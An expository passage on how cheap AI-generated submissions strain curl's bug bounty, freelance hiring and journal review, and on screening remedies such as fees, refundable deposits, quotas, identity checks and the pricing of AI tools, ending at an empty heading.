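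Many of the reports were worthless, and some were made up. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analyzes one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. According to the news site LWN, he first added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

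| Period | New reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, with payments | 3–4 a week (September) | About 5% (first half of the year) |
| April 2026, without payments | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | – |
| July 2026 | Intake closed | – |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | – |

False reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports doubled. Stenberg gives the April figures in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison quotes his May figure in the blog entry *26th May 2026* (2026). The participation rule predicts the drop in false reports, since a guess with a tiny chance of winning is pointless when there is no prize. It also implies that people who sent accurate reports were getting something other than money, such as public credit for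 finding a flaw.

Better AI tools probably contributed more to the improvement than the end of payments did. Maintainers of about 30 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Curl also left HackerOne in February and returned in March, which makes the effect of ending payments harder to isolate.

The new reports are more numerous and more useful. In 2025, the team received three or four reports a week with a 5 per cent success rate, so it found one real flaw about every six weeks. At one report a day and a 15 per cent success rate, it finds about one a week. These reports are worth checking, by the reasoning in the software company example, but each one takes hours or days to assess. If the average were four hours, ten reports a day would occupy five of the seven maintainers full-time.

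A screening fee would be a poor remedy for this kind of overload. Curl no longer pays reporters, so even a small fee could exceed what an accurate report is worth to the person sending it. If the report went unsent, the flaw would remain in the software, where criminals could find it with the same AI tools.

The project instead closed its intake for all of July 2026, and Stenberg judged the result "fine" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers had expected a flood of reports when they reopened. At the spring rate, reporters would have saved up more than 30, but only seven arrived in the first week, according to Stenberg's weekly update for August 8, 2026. The closure may therefore have prevented some reports rather than delayed them. It did not solve the longer-term problem, since about ten reports were arriving each day according to his update for October 24, 2026.

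On October 26, curl began handling reports of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg explained the change in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). He hopes that more people will share the work, though he does not expect each report to take less of it. The drawback is that attackers learn about these flaws slightly sooner. The project also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Both rules are too recent to have shown much effect.

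Limiting the number of reports would not necessarily limit the work of reviewing them. On November 5, curl received a single email listing 45 suspected security flaws and 23 ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The email came from a scanning service run by Anthropic, and the project had asked for the scan, but an uninvited reporter could also send many findings in one email.

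### What a cover letter used to reveal

Curl's maintainers can test a reported flaw by running the software, and AI now often supplies the code to trigger it. An employer can't test an applicant's work this way before hiring, so the effort behind an application matters more. Before AI, a letter written for a specific job could signal ability, as schooling does in Spence's model, provided that able workers found such letters easier to write.

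In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications those jobs attracted. The platform logged when a worker opened a job post and when the application arrived, so Galdin and Silbert could estimate how long each application took.

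A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on whether the worker seemed to have read the job post and understood the task. Skills, experience, grammar and tone counted for less. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for being tailored to the job.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
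| Median time spent on an application | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The later figures cover jobs posted from late March 2024, except for the number of applications. The last row compares the effect of a better proposal with that of a lower bid. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on the proposal improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $25.67 less. The drop to $14.85 understates the change because scores also became more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. One additional point was worth about $9 off the bid before ChatGPT and about $3 later.

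Effort also stopped indicating quality. Before ChatGPT, a given worker's proposals scored higher when they took longer to write, and workers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

To find out what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. They inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the bids and effort they chose, and estimated how much employers would pay for ability. Then they simulated the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when employers could compare little except price. Wages fell by 5 per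 cent, which roughly made up for the lower ability of those hired.

These hiring figures come from a simulation that assumes AI makes proposals completely uninformative and leaves out any help AI gives workers with the job itself. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform after it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52 per cent, and employers paid more attention to workers' past records. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages, although they call this result preliminary.

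The two studies are compatible. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, total hiring falls by only 1.5 per cent, and most of the change is in who gets the jobs, which market totals wouldn't show. Their estimates also suggest that past records are a weak replacement for letters, because workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Relying on past records also puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

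Some effort still carries information. Most workers sent the AI's draft with little or no editing, but Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending more time revising a draft. One standard deviation more editing time raised the chance of an offer by 0.29 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters.

Freelancer.com already charged a small fee for extra applications during this period. A free member could send six applications a month, while $4.99 bought 50 and $8.95 bought 100, or roughly ten cents for each extra application. Applications per job still more than doubled. The plan with 100 applications also included the AI writing tool, so the platform was selling workers extra applications along with a tool for writing them.

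### More papers for the same reviewers

Journals are under similar pressure. Springer Nature, one of the largest academic publishers, received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, over 30 per cent more than in 2024, according to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT's release. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that much of the increase came from manuscripts with strong signs of AI assistance, although this doesn't prove that AI caused all of it.

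Reviewers are already hard to find. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a discussion among journal editors, one editor says it takes about five invitations to get two reviews. At that rate, a journal that sends out 100 papers a year needs 500 invitations, or 710 if the number of papers rises by 42 per cent. Another editor points out that AI also helps conscientious authors improve their presentation, which makes their papers harder to reject at first glance, so more of them go on to specialist editors.

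There is less evidence on whether journals' and conferences' remedies work than on the growth in submissions. One of the clearest experiments is at IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, which charges $100 per paper but waives the fee if none of the paper's authors appear on any other submission. *AI-generated conference submissions* (Tiwari, 2026), a message to a mailing list for programming-language researchers, quotes the rule.

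A researcher who submits one paper pays nothing if none of the co-authors has another submission. If the researcher submits a second paper, neither qualifies for the waiver, so the total rises from nothing to $200. Each paper after that costs another $100. A student with only one paper also loses the waiver if a supervisor who co-authored it has another submission.

For someone who values an acceptance at $5,000, a $100 fee is worth paying whenever the chance of success is above 2 per cent. The fee should therefore discourage mass submission of nearly hopeless papers, but not of moderately convincing ones. Someone who submitted 50 AI-written papers under one name would owe $5,000, but could avoid the fee by using 50 false names unless the organisers checked identities. Tiwari supports the fee as a way to deter entirely AI-generated papers, but suggests adjusting it to the wealth of the author's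 country.

The rule alone cannot show whether the fee improved the conference's papers or reviews. Even a large drop in submissions could mean either that authors abandoned weak papers or that they took them to a conference that charges nothing. To tell which happened, the organisers would need to compare review scores before and after the change and trace where the missing papers went.

### What economics journals charge

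Economics journals have used submission fees for much longer. Fourie surveyed 500 highly ranked ones in July 2026, using AI agents to collect their terms and checking a sample by hand. He found that 113, or 22.6 per cent, charge for each submission. The share falls from 68 per cent among the 50 highest-ranked journals to 2 per cent among the 50 lowest. The median fee is $143. Of the 66 journals he could match to a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fee and only one had lowered it but still charged one.

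A likely reason for this pattern is that authors gain more from publishing in a top journal than in the next one down. At a low-ranked journal the gain is small, so even a modest fee would send them elsewhere. But the survey records only prices, so it can't show how many authors a fee deters or whether their papers are worse than those of authors who pay. Fourie cites a study of accounting and finance journals which found that fees narrowed the choice of journals for authors with fewer resources. In his own sample, 88 journals offer waivers to authors in low-income countries.

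Fees can also give a journal a reason to welcome bad papers. If rejecting a hopeless paper without outside review takes $25 of an editor's time, a journal that charges the median fee of $143 keeps $118. A good paper brings in the same fee but needs referees and much more of the editor's attention. A journal that receives 1,000 more hopeless papers earns an additional $118,000 if it rejects them all quickly.

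The same problem arises if the journal passes the money on to referees. Fourie calculates the pay available per report by dividing the fee by the average number of reports per submission. If 40 per cent of papers go to referees and each needs 2.5 reports, the average is one report per submission, and referees could earn $143 per report. If a wave of bad papers reduces the reviewed share to 20 per cent, that amount doubles to $286. The journal can then pay referees more because authors are sending it worse papers. Its reputation limits how far it can exploit this, but quickly rejecting bad papers does that reputation little harm.

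### Waiting is also a price

A journal without a fee can still be expensive to try. Authors may usually submit a manuscript to only one journal at a time, so a slow rejection delays every later attempt. In a simple version of Fourie's model, the fee that keeps reviewing within a journal's capacity is

*fee* = *prize* × (1 − *z* − *h*)

where the prize is what the author gains over publishing at the next journal down, after allowing for the delay. The share of potential reviewing work that the journal can handle is *z*, and *h* is the share of the prize that authors already lose by waiting. If the result is negative, the fee is zero.

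Suppose publication is worth $1,000 to an author and the journal can handle 60 per cent of potential submissions. To discourage enough authors, the fee and the cost of waiting must total $400. If waiting costs authors $250, the journal needs to charge $150. If faster decisions reduce the cost of waiting to $50, the journal needs a $350 fee to keep its workload the same. If it speeds up without raising its fee, it will attract more submissions.

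Waiting also burdens some authors more than others. A doctoral student with one manuscript may need a decision before looking for a job. Someone with 20 AI-written manuscripts can send them to 20 journals at once and has less reason to worry about a delay to any one manuscript. Like a computing puzzle, waiting raises no money for reviewing.

Fourie's main open question is where authors submit their papers when a fee deters them. Almost none of the lowest-ranked journals charge a fee, so an author avoiding a top journal's fee could submit to one of those. Fourie suggests studying journals that have changed their fees, to see how many submissions they lost and where those papers later appeared.

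### AI checking against AI generation

Journals could also use AI to check papers, but this may not make review any faster. In Bichler and Gopal's model, journals receive three kinds of papers: genuine papers that make a contribution, flawed papers that contain errors or invented results, and marginal papers that are correct but unimportant. An AI check can catch flawed papers, but it lets marginal ones through because they contain no errors, so people still have to decide whether they matter.

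In the model, the average time in review is 1 ÷ (*capacity* − *arrivals*), where *capacity* is the number of papers reviewers can handle each month and *arrivals* is the number they receive each month. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Capacity per month | Genuine papers | Flawed papers reaching reviewers | Marginal papers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI checking | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 month |
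| AI checking | 22 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 5 days |
| AI checking and cheaper writing | 22 | 12 | 1 | 8 | 1 month |

The AI check removes three flawed papers and saves reviewers enough time to handle two more. Five additional marginal papers cancel out that gain. With a sixth, papers would arrive as fast as reviewers could handle them, and the queue would keep growing. Bichler and Gopal's general rule is that AI checking shortens review only if it saves more capacity than the additional submissions use.

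This result is theoretical, without data on actual review times, and assumes that the journal cannot quickly recruit more reviewers. But there is some evidence that AI produces the kind of paper that causes the problem. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study with code and data. In blind comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints for experimental rigour and lower for novelty and significance. Reviewers who saw only the text also struggled to identify errors. They flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

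*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models a journal where more people agree to review because AI lets them produce a plausible report with little effort. The editor receives more reports but learns less from them, so letting reviewers use AI may not solve the shortage. AI causes the same problem with cover letters, where it replaces applicants' effort.

In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes that authors submit a 1,500-word summary and an appendix of any length that software can verify. AI would check the appendix, while human reviewers would read only the summary and decide whether the research was worth doing. Reviewers would have less to read for each paper, including marginal ones. But AI can write a 1,500-word summary with even less compute than a full manuscript, so the proposal would still need another way to limit the number of submissions.

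## Do refundable deposits or quotas screen better than flat fees?

A flat fee costs a careful author as much as a careless one. People lose a refundable deposit only if their submissions turn out badly, while a quota limits how many times each person may submit, regardless of how much they can pay. In July 2026 the cryptocurrency project Decred announced in *Bounty Program Resumes* (2026) that anyone reporting a security flaw must put down a refundable $5 deposit. In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

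### What a deposit costs good and bad senders

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, designed a deposit for email that they call an attention bond. It works as follows:

1. The recipient announces an amount.
2. A stranger who wants to reach the recipient attaches that amount to the message. Without it, the mail system deletes the message.
3. The recipient reads the message and either returns the money or keeps it.
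4. The recipient can put welcome senders on a list, and they need no deposit from then on.

Suppose each message requires a $10 deposit, and recipients reject 5 per cent of a careful sender's messages and 99 per cent of a careless sender's. The careful sender expects to lose $0.50 per message and the careless one $9.90, so the deposit costs the careless sender about 20 times as much. In the participation rule, the fee *f* becomes *q* · *D*, where *D* is the deposit and *q* is the chance of losing it. A deposit therefore works like a fee due only on rejection, whereas Fourie's fee is due on acceptance. Like the email puzzles that became easier for senders with a good record, a deposit burdens careful senders less, but the loss depends on each message rather than on the sender's record.

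A refundable deposit gives an institution far more room for error in setting the amount than a flat fee does. The software company that pays $500 for a genuine flaw had to set its fee between $4.95 and $50 to deter the careless finder and keep the careful one. If it instead takes a deposit and returns it for any report made in good faith, even a mistaken one, the range is much wider. A careful finder whom the company misjudges 5 per cent of the time will still accept any deposit up to $1,000, while a deposit of $5 is enough to deter the careless finder, who loses it 99 per cent of the time.

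The refund rule matters as much as the amount. If the company kept the deposit whenever it paid no prize, the careful finder, who wins only three times in ten, would stop submitting reports once the deposit reached about $71. Decred returns the deposit for every valid report and may return it for a rejected one if the reporter acted in good faith and followed the rules.

A deposit works only if the company can tell honest mistakes from guesses. If AI made guesses look so plausible that the company returned 60 per cent of the careless finder's deposits, a $10 deposit would cost only $4 per report on average. Each report earns $4.95, so the careless finder would go back to sending large numbers of them. The same would happen if overworked engineers returned deposits on reports they had not read.

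Loder and colleagues show that a deposit can do better than a perfect filter for email. Suppose an advertisement is worth $5 to the sender but takes attention the recipient values at $1. A perfect filter, which blocks everything the recipient would rather not read, would delete it. If the sender instead posts a $2 deposit that the recipient can keep, the message gets through, leaving the recipient $1 better off and the sender $3 better off.

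*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2003) points out that a charge on messages can also help the senders who pay it. Suppose someone receives 100 advertisements and reads 20 at random. An advertisement that would earn $5 if read is worth $1 to send. If a charge drives away the 60 least profitable advertisements, each remaining one has a one in two chance of being read, and the same advertisement is worth $2.50. The recipient may also read more messages if the remaining ones are more useful.

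The careful sender loses 50 cents per message on average, but needs $10 for each message awaiting a decision and loses all of it one time in 20. Workers at Britain's employment tribunals faced a similar problem, because they could usually claim the fee back if they won but had to risk it first. Levine noted in *Attention Bonds* (2008), on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, that two dollars would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone writing from a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who probably had no bank account to pay it from.

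### Who should hold the deposit and judge the message?

A recipient who may keep deposits has a reason to ask for too much. Loder and colleagues assume, in the simplest version of their model, that recipients keep every deposit. The best deposit for society then equals the average harm a message does to the recipient. The best deposit for the recipient is half the sum of that harm and the most any sender could gain.

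Suppose the value of messages to their senders is spread evenly between $0 and $10, and each message does $2 of harm on average. The best deposit for society is $2, which 80 per cent of senders pay. The recipient does better by asking for $6, although only 40 per cent of senders pay it. Per potential message, the recipient's average gain rises from zero to $1.60, while the combined gain to sender and recipient falls from $3.20 to $2.40.

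Recipients can also cheat by keeping the deposit on a message they were glad to receive, or by pretending to be interested in a subject to attract deposits from people who write about it. Levine expected criminals to trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits. AI-assisted job applications would make this easy. After ChatGPT's release, jobs on Freelancer.com attracted about 63 applications each, so a fake employer who required a $10 deposit could take around $630 from one advertisement.

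Loder and colleagues give four reasons why an honest recipient might return the money anyway:

- Returning it shows the sender that the recipient wants to stay in touch.
- A reputation for returning deposits attracts good senders.
- Senders with little time will write to whoever asks for least.
- Two people who expect to write to each other often can save trouble by not charging.

These reasons are strongest when senders can choose between recipients. But someone who finds a flaw in one company's product has to report it to that company, and an author may need a particular journal for promotion. In such cases, the recipient can keep deposits unfairly without losing much.

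One remedy is to have someone other than the person who judges a message hold or receive the deposit. *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam* (Joseph and Thevaranjan, 2008) compares postage with a bond held by an intermediary. Loder and colleagues suggest that lost deposits could go to a charity, a government or other users, so that the recipient gains nothing by rejecting a message. A reader also suggested charity in a comment on programmer Bram Cohen's post *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. But recipients are then no longer paid for their attention, so they lose the reason to accept the $5 advertisement.

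A judge with no stake may also be too lenient, because keeping someone's money leads to arguments and returning it is easy. If the judge returned nine in ten of the deposits that careless senders should lose, a $10 deposit would cost those senders about $1 per message. An institution could limit this leniency by publishing how often it keeps deposits and checking a sample of decisions, though both take reviewers' time.

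A small deposit gives whoever decides on refunds less reason to cheat. Decred judges the reports and decides on refunds, but at $5 each, wrongly rejecting 100 reports would gain it at most $500, and finders would soon stop submitting them. For large deposits, an outside holder and a right of appeal are probably worth the cost. It may also be better for one institution to set the amount. Anderson and de Palma find that a single gatekeeper does better than recipients who each set their own price, as long as unwanted messages are only a moderate nuisance.

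### How a quota makes authors choose

A quota requires no payment and no judgement about a submitter's good faith. arXiv introduced its monthly limit after monthly submissions had almost doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Lawford lists several journals with similar rules. *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight new submissions in 24 months. From January 2027, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will allow each author three submissions a year and no more than two rejections without review. The second limit works like a deposit, except that authors risk losing the right to submit instead of money.

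Lawford argues that a quota does more than reduce numbers. An author who may submit two manuscripts and has ten will send the best two, so the journal benefits from the author's private knowledge without having to judge the other eight. Suppose each manuscript's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If an author has *M* manuscripts and may submit *K*, the average value of those submitted is

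1 − (*K* + 1) ÷ (2(*M* + 1)).

With a quota of two, the average quality of submissions is 0.70 for an author with four manuscripts, 0.86 with ten and 0.93 with 20. Without a limit, authors would submit everything and the average would be 0.50. If AI helps authors produce more drafts, those under a quota have more to choose from and leave out any poor ones. The model does not cover authors who respond to AI by putting less work into every manuscript.

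Under a quota, authors only have to know which of their papers are better, not how good each one is, which they judge badly. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference where the median author expected a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, although only about 25 per cent of papers got in. At another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. An overconfident author may pay a fee for a hopeless paper, but will still choose sensibly under a quota.

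### When does a quota beat a fee?

Lawford compares a fee with a quota by setting the fee so that reviewers receive the same number of papers under both. If every author responds to the fee in the same way, the fee does better, because some authors have five excellent manuscripts and others have none. A fee lets the first group submit all five and the second submit nothing, while a quota of two sets the same limit for both.

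The fee loses this advantage when authors differ in how much a dollar matters to them. In the table's example, authors have ten manuscripts each and submit an average of two. Half the authors are less sensitive to the fee than average, and half are more sensitive by the same percentage.

| Difference from average sensitivity | Papers per less sensitive author | Papers per more sensitive author | Average value with the fee | Average value with the quota |
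|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The quota screens better than the fee once authors' sensitivity to the fee differs by more than about 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, the less sensitive authors submit their third- and fourth-best papers, while the others hold back even good ones. Incomes differ by far more than 15 per cent between doctoral students and professors, and between countries, although grants and employers pay many of the fees.

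Lawford's general condition also allows some authors to be better than others. Each author has a cut-off, the value below which a manuscript isn't worth the fee. It runs from 0, where the author submits everything, to 1, where the author submits nothing. The quota gives reviewers papers of at least equal average value when

*σ*² + 2*γ* ≥ *K*(*M* − *K*) ÷ (*M*²(*M* + 1)).

Here *σ*² is the variance of the cut-offs across authors. The covariance *γ* is positive when better authors have higher cut-offs, meaning that the fee discourages them more. The right-hand side measures the fee's advantage in flexibility, which is 0.0145 in the example with ten manuscripts and a quota of two.

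Fees therefore do better when authors respond to them in similar ways or when the people they discourage least are also the best authors. In the 20 per cent row, the fee would again do better if the less sensitive authors' manuscripts were better by more than about 0.07 on average and everyone submitted as many as before. This could happen if authors with strong records win grants that pay the fee, but the opposite happens if the best work comes from people without funding.

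When authors have enough manuscripts, the fee shuts out the more sensitive ones entirely. If half the authors are one and a half times as sensitive as the rest and the fee holds submissions to an average of two per author, the more sensitive half's cut-off reaches 1, the value of a perfect manuscript, once everyone has 12 manuscripts. The less sensitive authors then send four papers each, with an average value of 0.83, compared with 0.88 under the quota.

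The more sensitive authors are completely excluded only if manuscript value has a maximum. If a manuscript could be worth any amount, they would still submit an occasional exceptional one. The gap in average value also shrinks as manuscripts become more abundant, because reviewers see only excellent papers under either system. With 100 manuscripts per author, the averages are 0.980 and 0.985, so the fee barely lowers the value of what reviewers read, though it still excludes half the authors.

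An institution could use a quota to limit extreme numbers of submissions and a small fee to discourage marginal papers. *California Management Review* added a fee in September 2026 because its limits on submissions had not been enough. Letting authors sell unused submission rights would give quotas some of a fee's flexibility, but would make access depend on money again.

### Quotas and false identities

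A quota works only if the institution can tell people apart. Suppose a journal allows two submissions per account and a false account costs $3 to create. Someone with 100 AI-written papers needs 49 extra accounts, which cost $147, so the quota amounts to a fee of about $1.50 for each additional paper. This person no longer has to choose which papers to submit, while honest authors still have to hold back good work. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that institutions need both a limit and identity checks, because people can evade a limit by opening more accounts, and identity checks alone don't limit volume.

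Real people can lend their names too. If a journal counts a paper only against the quota of the person who uploads it, co-authors can take turns uploading, but if it counts the paper in full against every co-author's quota, people have a reason not to collaborate. Companies can file through subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities with genuine registrations.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, limits every author to 20 papers for 2027. It also allows each person only one paper on which no author has had a paper accepted at a major machine-learning conference or journal. ICLR warns authors who exceed a limit when they submit their abstracts, and rejects the excess at random if they don't withdraw enough papers. A newly invented author has no accepted papers, so the second limit reduces the number of papers someone can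 submit under a false name alone from 20 to one. Someone with 50 false names could still submit 50 papers unless the organisers checked authors' identities.

Even a perfectly enforced quota does not limit how many people submit or how long their submissions are, and authors can send their other papers to a journal without a quota. *Flow-by-Flow* estimates how long a quota delays overload by simulating institutions whose reviewing capacity grows more slowly than their workload. Where submissions grow by 50 to 100 per cent a year, a quota that takes up no reviewer time postpones overload in about 80 per cent of the simulations, typically by three years. Where they grow by 10 to 27 per cent, it postpones overload in about half. These results depend on assumed growth rates, including for the work each submission takes. When that work stays constant, the quota prevents overload for the whole 30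 years of the simulation.

Identity checks create personal data that the institution must protect, and they can exclude people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to remain anonymous. A quota would also be hard to justify in courts because people have a right to bring a claim, which the UK Supreme Court stressed when it struck down tribunal fees.

### Two routes for applicants

ICLR's rule relies partly on a record that is hard to fake. In Qian and Yu's model, employers should likewise rely more on credentials the more applicants differ in their skill at exaggerating. This holds however employers use cover letters and similar materials, even if they hire some applicants by lottery.

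Hiring by credentials alone would shut out good applicants who have no record yet, so Qian and Yu add a second route. The employer hires people with strong credentials directly, without asking for a cover letter or test assignment. Some of the other applicants may choose to submit such material, and the employer holds them to a very demanding standard that depends on their credentials.

A high standard can still screen out weak applicants because even the most skilled exaggerators have a limit. Suppose applicants' hidden quality runs from 0 to 5, and the most skilled exaggerators would overstate theirs by up to 10 points to get the job. If the employer requires a score of 13, nobody whose hidden quality is below 3 will find the effort worthwhile, so everyone who qualifies is reasonably good. But even an applicant with a hidden quality of 5 must exaggerate by 8 points, so many excellent applicants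 who are bad at exaggerating fail.

The second route becomes less useful as applicants differ more in their skill at exaggerating, because a smaller share of them is near the upper limit. Once the spread in skill is large, doubling it roughly halves the employer's gain over using credentials alone. Qian and Yu show that even then, this simple design captures almost all of the gain that any system could achieve.

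They also find that employers may ask applicants for too much work. An employer who cares only about whom it hires has no reason to drop a laborious assignment, even if the assignment no longer changes who gets hired. The wasted effort can approach the whole value of the job to the applicants. Dropping the assignment for applicants with strong records saves work and need not lead to worse hires.

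How well this design works depends on the records, which were a poor guide to workers' ability on Freelancer.com. It should work better where a record is based on careful checking by others, such as a history of confirmed security flaws. A company could waive the deposit for people with such a history and require a $5 deposit from newcomers.

### Charging for the AI tool

The price of the AI tool itself also affects what readers can infer from a polished submission. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* models applicants who can write a letter themselves or pay for AI help, while the employer sees only the finished letter. The AI provider can charge a membership fee, a per-use price, or both.

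Suppose an employer can judge applicants only by how polished their letters are. Each extra unit of polish takes a weaker applicant $10 worth of effort by hand and an abler one $6 worth. With AI, it takes only $3 worth of editing for the weaker applicant and $2 worth for the abler one. The weaker applicant would spend up to $20 to pass as able, so the abler one must produce a letter so polished that matching it would cost the weaker one at least $20.

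| Price of AI | Weaker applicant's cost per extra unit | Abler applicant's cost per extra unit | Polish needed to prevent copying | Abler applicant's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | $10 | $6 | 2 units | $12 |
| $1 per use | $4 | $3 | 5 units | $15 |
| $5 per use | $8 | $6 (by hand) | 2.5 units | $15 |
| $7 membership, free use | $3 after joining | $6 by hand, $2 after joining | 4.3 units | $15.67 |

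With a price per use, polish always costs the abler applicant less, so a better letter remains a sign of ability. A membership fee can reverse this. Suppose the fee is $7. The weaker applicant saves $7 per unit of polish by using AI and joins once the letter needs one unit. The abler one saves only $4 per unit and doesn't join until the letter needs 1.75 units. Between those points, improving the letter costs the weaker applicant $3 per unit and the abler one $6, so a slightly better letter no longer indicates ability. The abler applicant has to improve the letter much more to stand out, and when that costs more than recognition is worth, both may send the same letter.

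The more able applicant spends more than the original $12 in all three cases with AI, even at $1 per use, where each unit of polish costs half as much as it did by hand. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* finds that this extra spending can outweigh the effort AI saves, leaving society worse off even when employers still identify everyone correctly.

Providers may not choose the prices that keep letters informative about ability. A single provider can earn the most by charging for membership and offering use below cost or free, because weaker applicants will pay a lot to avoid the effort of writing. If two or more providers offer the same tool, competition removes the membership fee and sets the price per use at the cost of computing, which makes letters informative again. But development costs may leave room for only one provider. The analysis is theoretical, assumes only two levels of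 ability, and does not estimate the size of these effects in a real market.

A government could tax each use, and in this example a price of $7 would stop weaker applicants from using AI for letters. But the tax would also fall on every other use of the tool, such as translating a letter or correcting grammar. An employer can avoid these side effects by asking for evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. However, *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* finds that when employers test more, a provider may respond by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and employers can end up learning less.

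### Money buys any number of attempts

Another weakness of flat subscriptions is that each additional submission is free. Someone who pays $20 a month for an AI tool and sends 1,000 applications pays only two cents for each. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that any single payment covering many submissions, including a deposit, brings back the original problem.

A separate charge for each submission avoids that, but *Flow-by-Flow* objects more broadly that people's wealth differs enormously, while everyone has the same number of hours in a day. A fee high enough to limit a rich company would exclude many people. If the company expects each attempt to earn more than the fee, it can buy as many attempts as it wants, so the fee taxes volume without capping it.

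The objection applies most strongly to submissions that remain profitable after the charge. With a $10 deposit, the careless finder would lose an average of $4.95 per report, or about $5,000 on 1,000 reports, however rich they were. But if better AI raised the expected prize to $15 and the finder still lost nearly every deposit, they would make about $5 per report, and the deposit would not limit how many they sent. A quota with reliable identity checks would still limit this finder to two reports.

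*Flow-by-Flow* describes requiring a wait instead of a fee for submissions above the limit. The submitter waits at an office that checks their identity at the beginning and end, and then receives a code for one submission. The basic wait might be two hours, with more for longer documents. A company could hire people to wait, but 100,000 submissions would still require 100,000 separate waits. But if the hired person is paid $30 an hour, a submission worth $10,000 remains profitable until the wait exceeds 333 hours. The paper presents this scheme only to show that its requirements can be met, and calls for something less burdensome because waiting is hardest for people who are disabled or live far from an office.

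| Design | What it needs | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per submission | Good submitters who expect to gain more than bad ones | People with little money, or whose good work earns them little |
| Refundable deposit | Accurate review and a judge who doesn't profit from rejections | People who can't spare the cash or risk losing it by mistake |
| Quota | Reliable identity checks and authors who can rank their own work | Authors with more good work than the limit allows |
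| Two routes | Records that are informative and hard to fake | Good newcomers who are bad at presenting themselves |
| Price per use of AI tools | No cheaper tool to switch to | People who need AI for honest help with writing |
| Supervised waiting | Offices that can check identity | People who are disabled, live far away or can't take time off |

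## How long does a barrier made of computing costs last?

A $5 deposit is still $5 a year later, but computation keeps getting cheaper. This weakens the computational puzzles that institutions set, as well as barriers that nobody set deliberately, such as the price of having an AI system write a report or look for weaknesses in a company's network.

### Three costs that fall at different speeds

The price of a computing operation, meaning one basic calculation on a bought or rented chip, falls fairly slowly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold each year. The price can also rise for a while. On October 1, 2026, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent, according to *Nebius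 (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

The number of operations needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods. In image recognition, it halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, the price of an operation falls fourfold and the number a task needs falls about 40-fold, so the cost of the task should fall about 160-fold. The actual cost of training a program to label pictures with 93 per cent accuracy fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

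The price of using a model with a given ability depends on hardware prices, the efficiency of the methods used, and providers' markups. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run models through tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper looked at open-weight models, whose providers can't charge much more than their costs because anyone can download and run the models, and then adjusted for falling hardware prices. Better methods alone accounted for about a threefold fall each year.

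### How fast does AI get cheaper?

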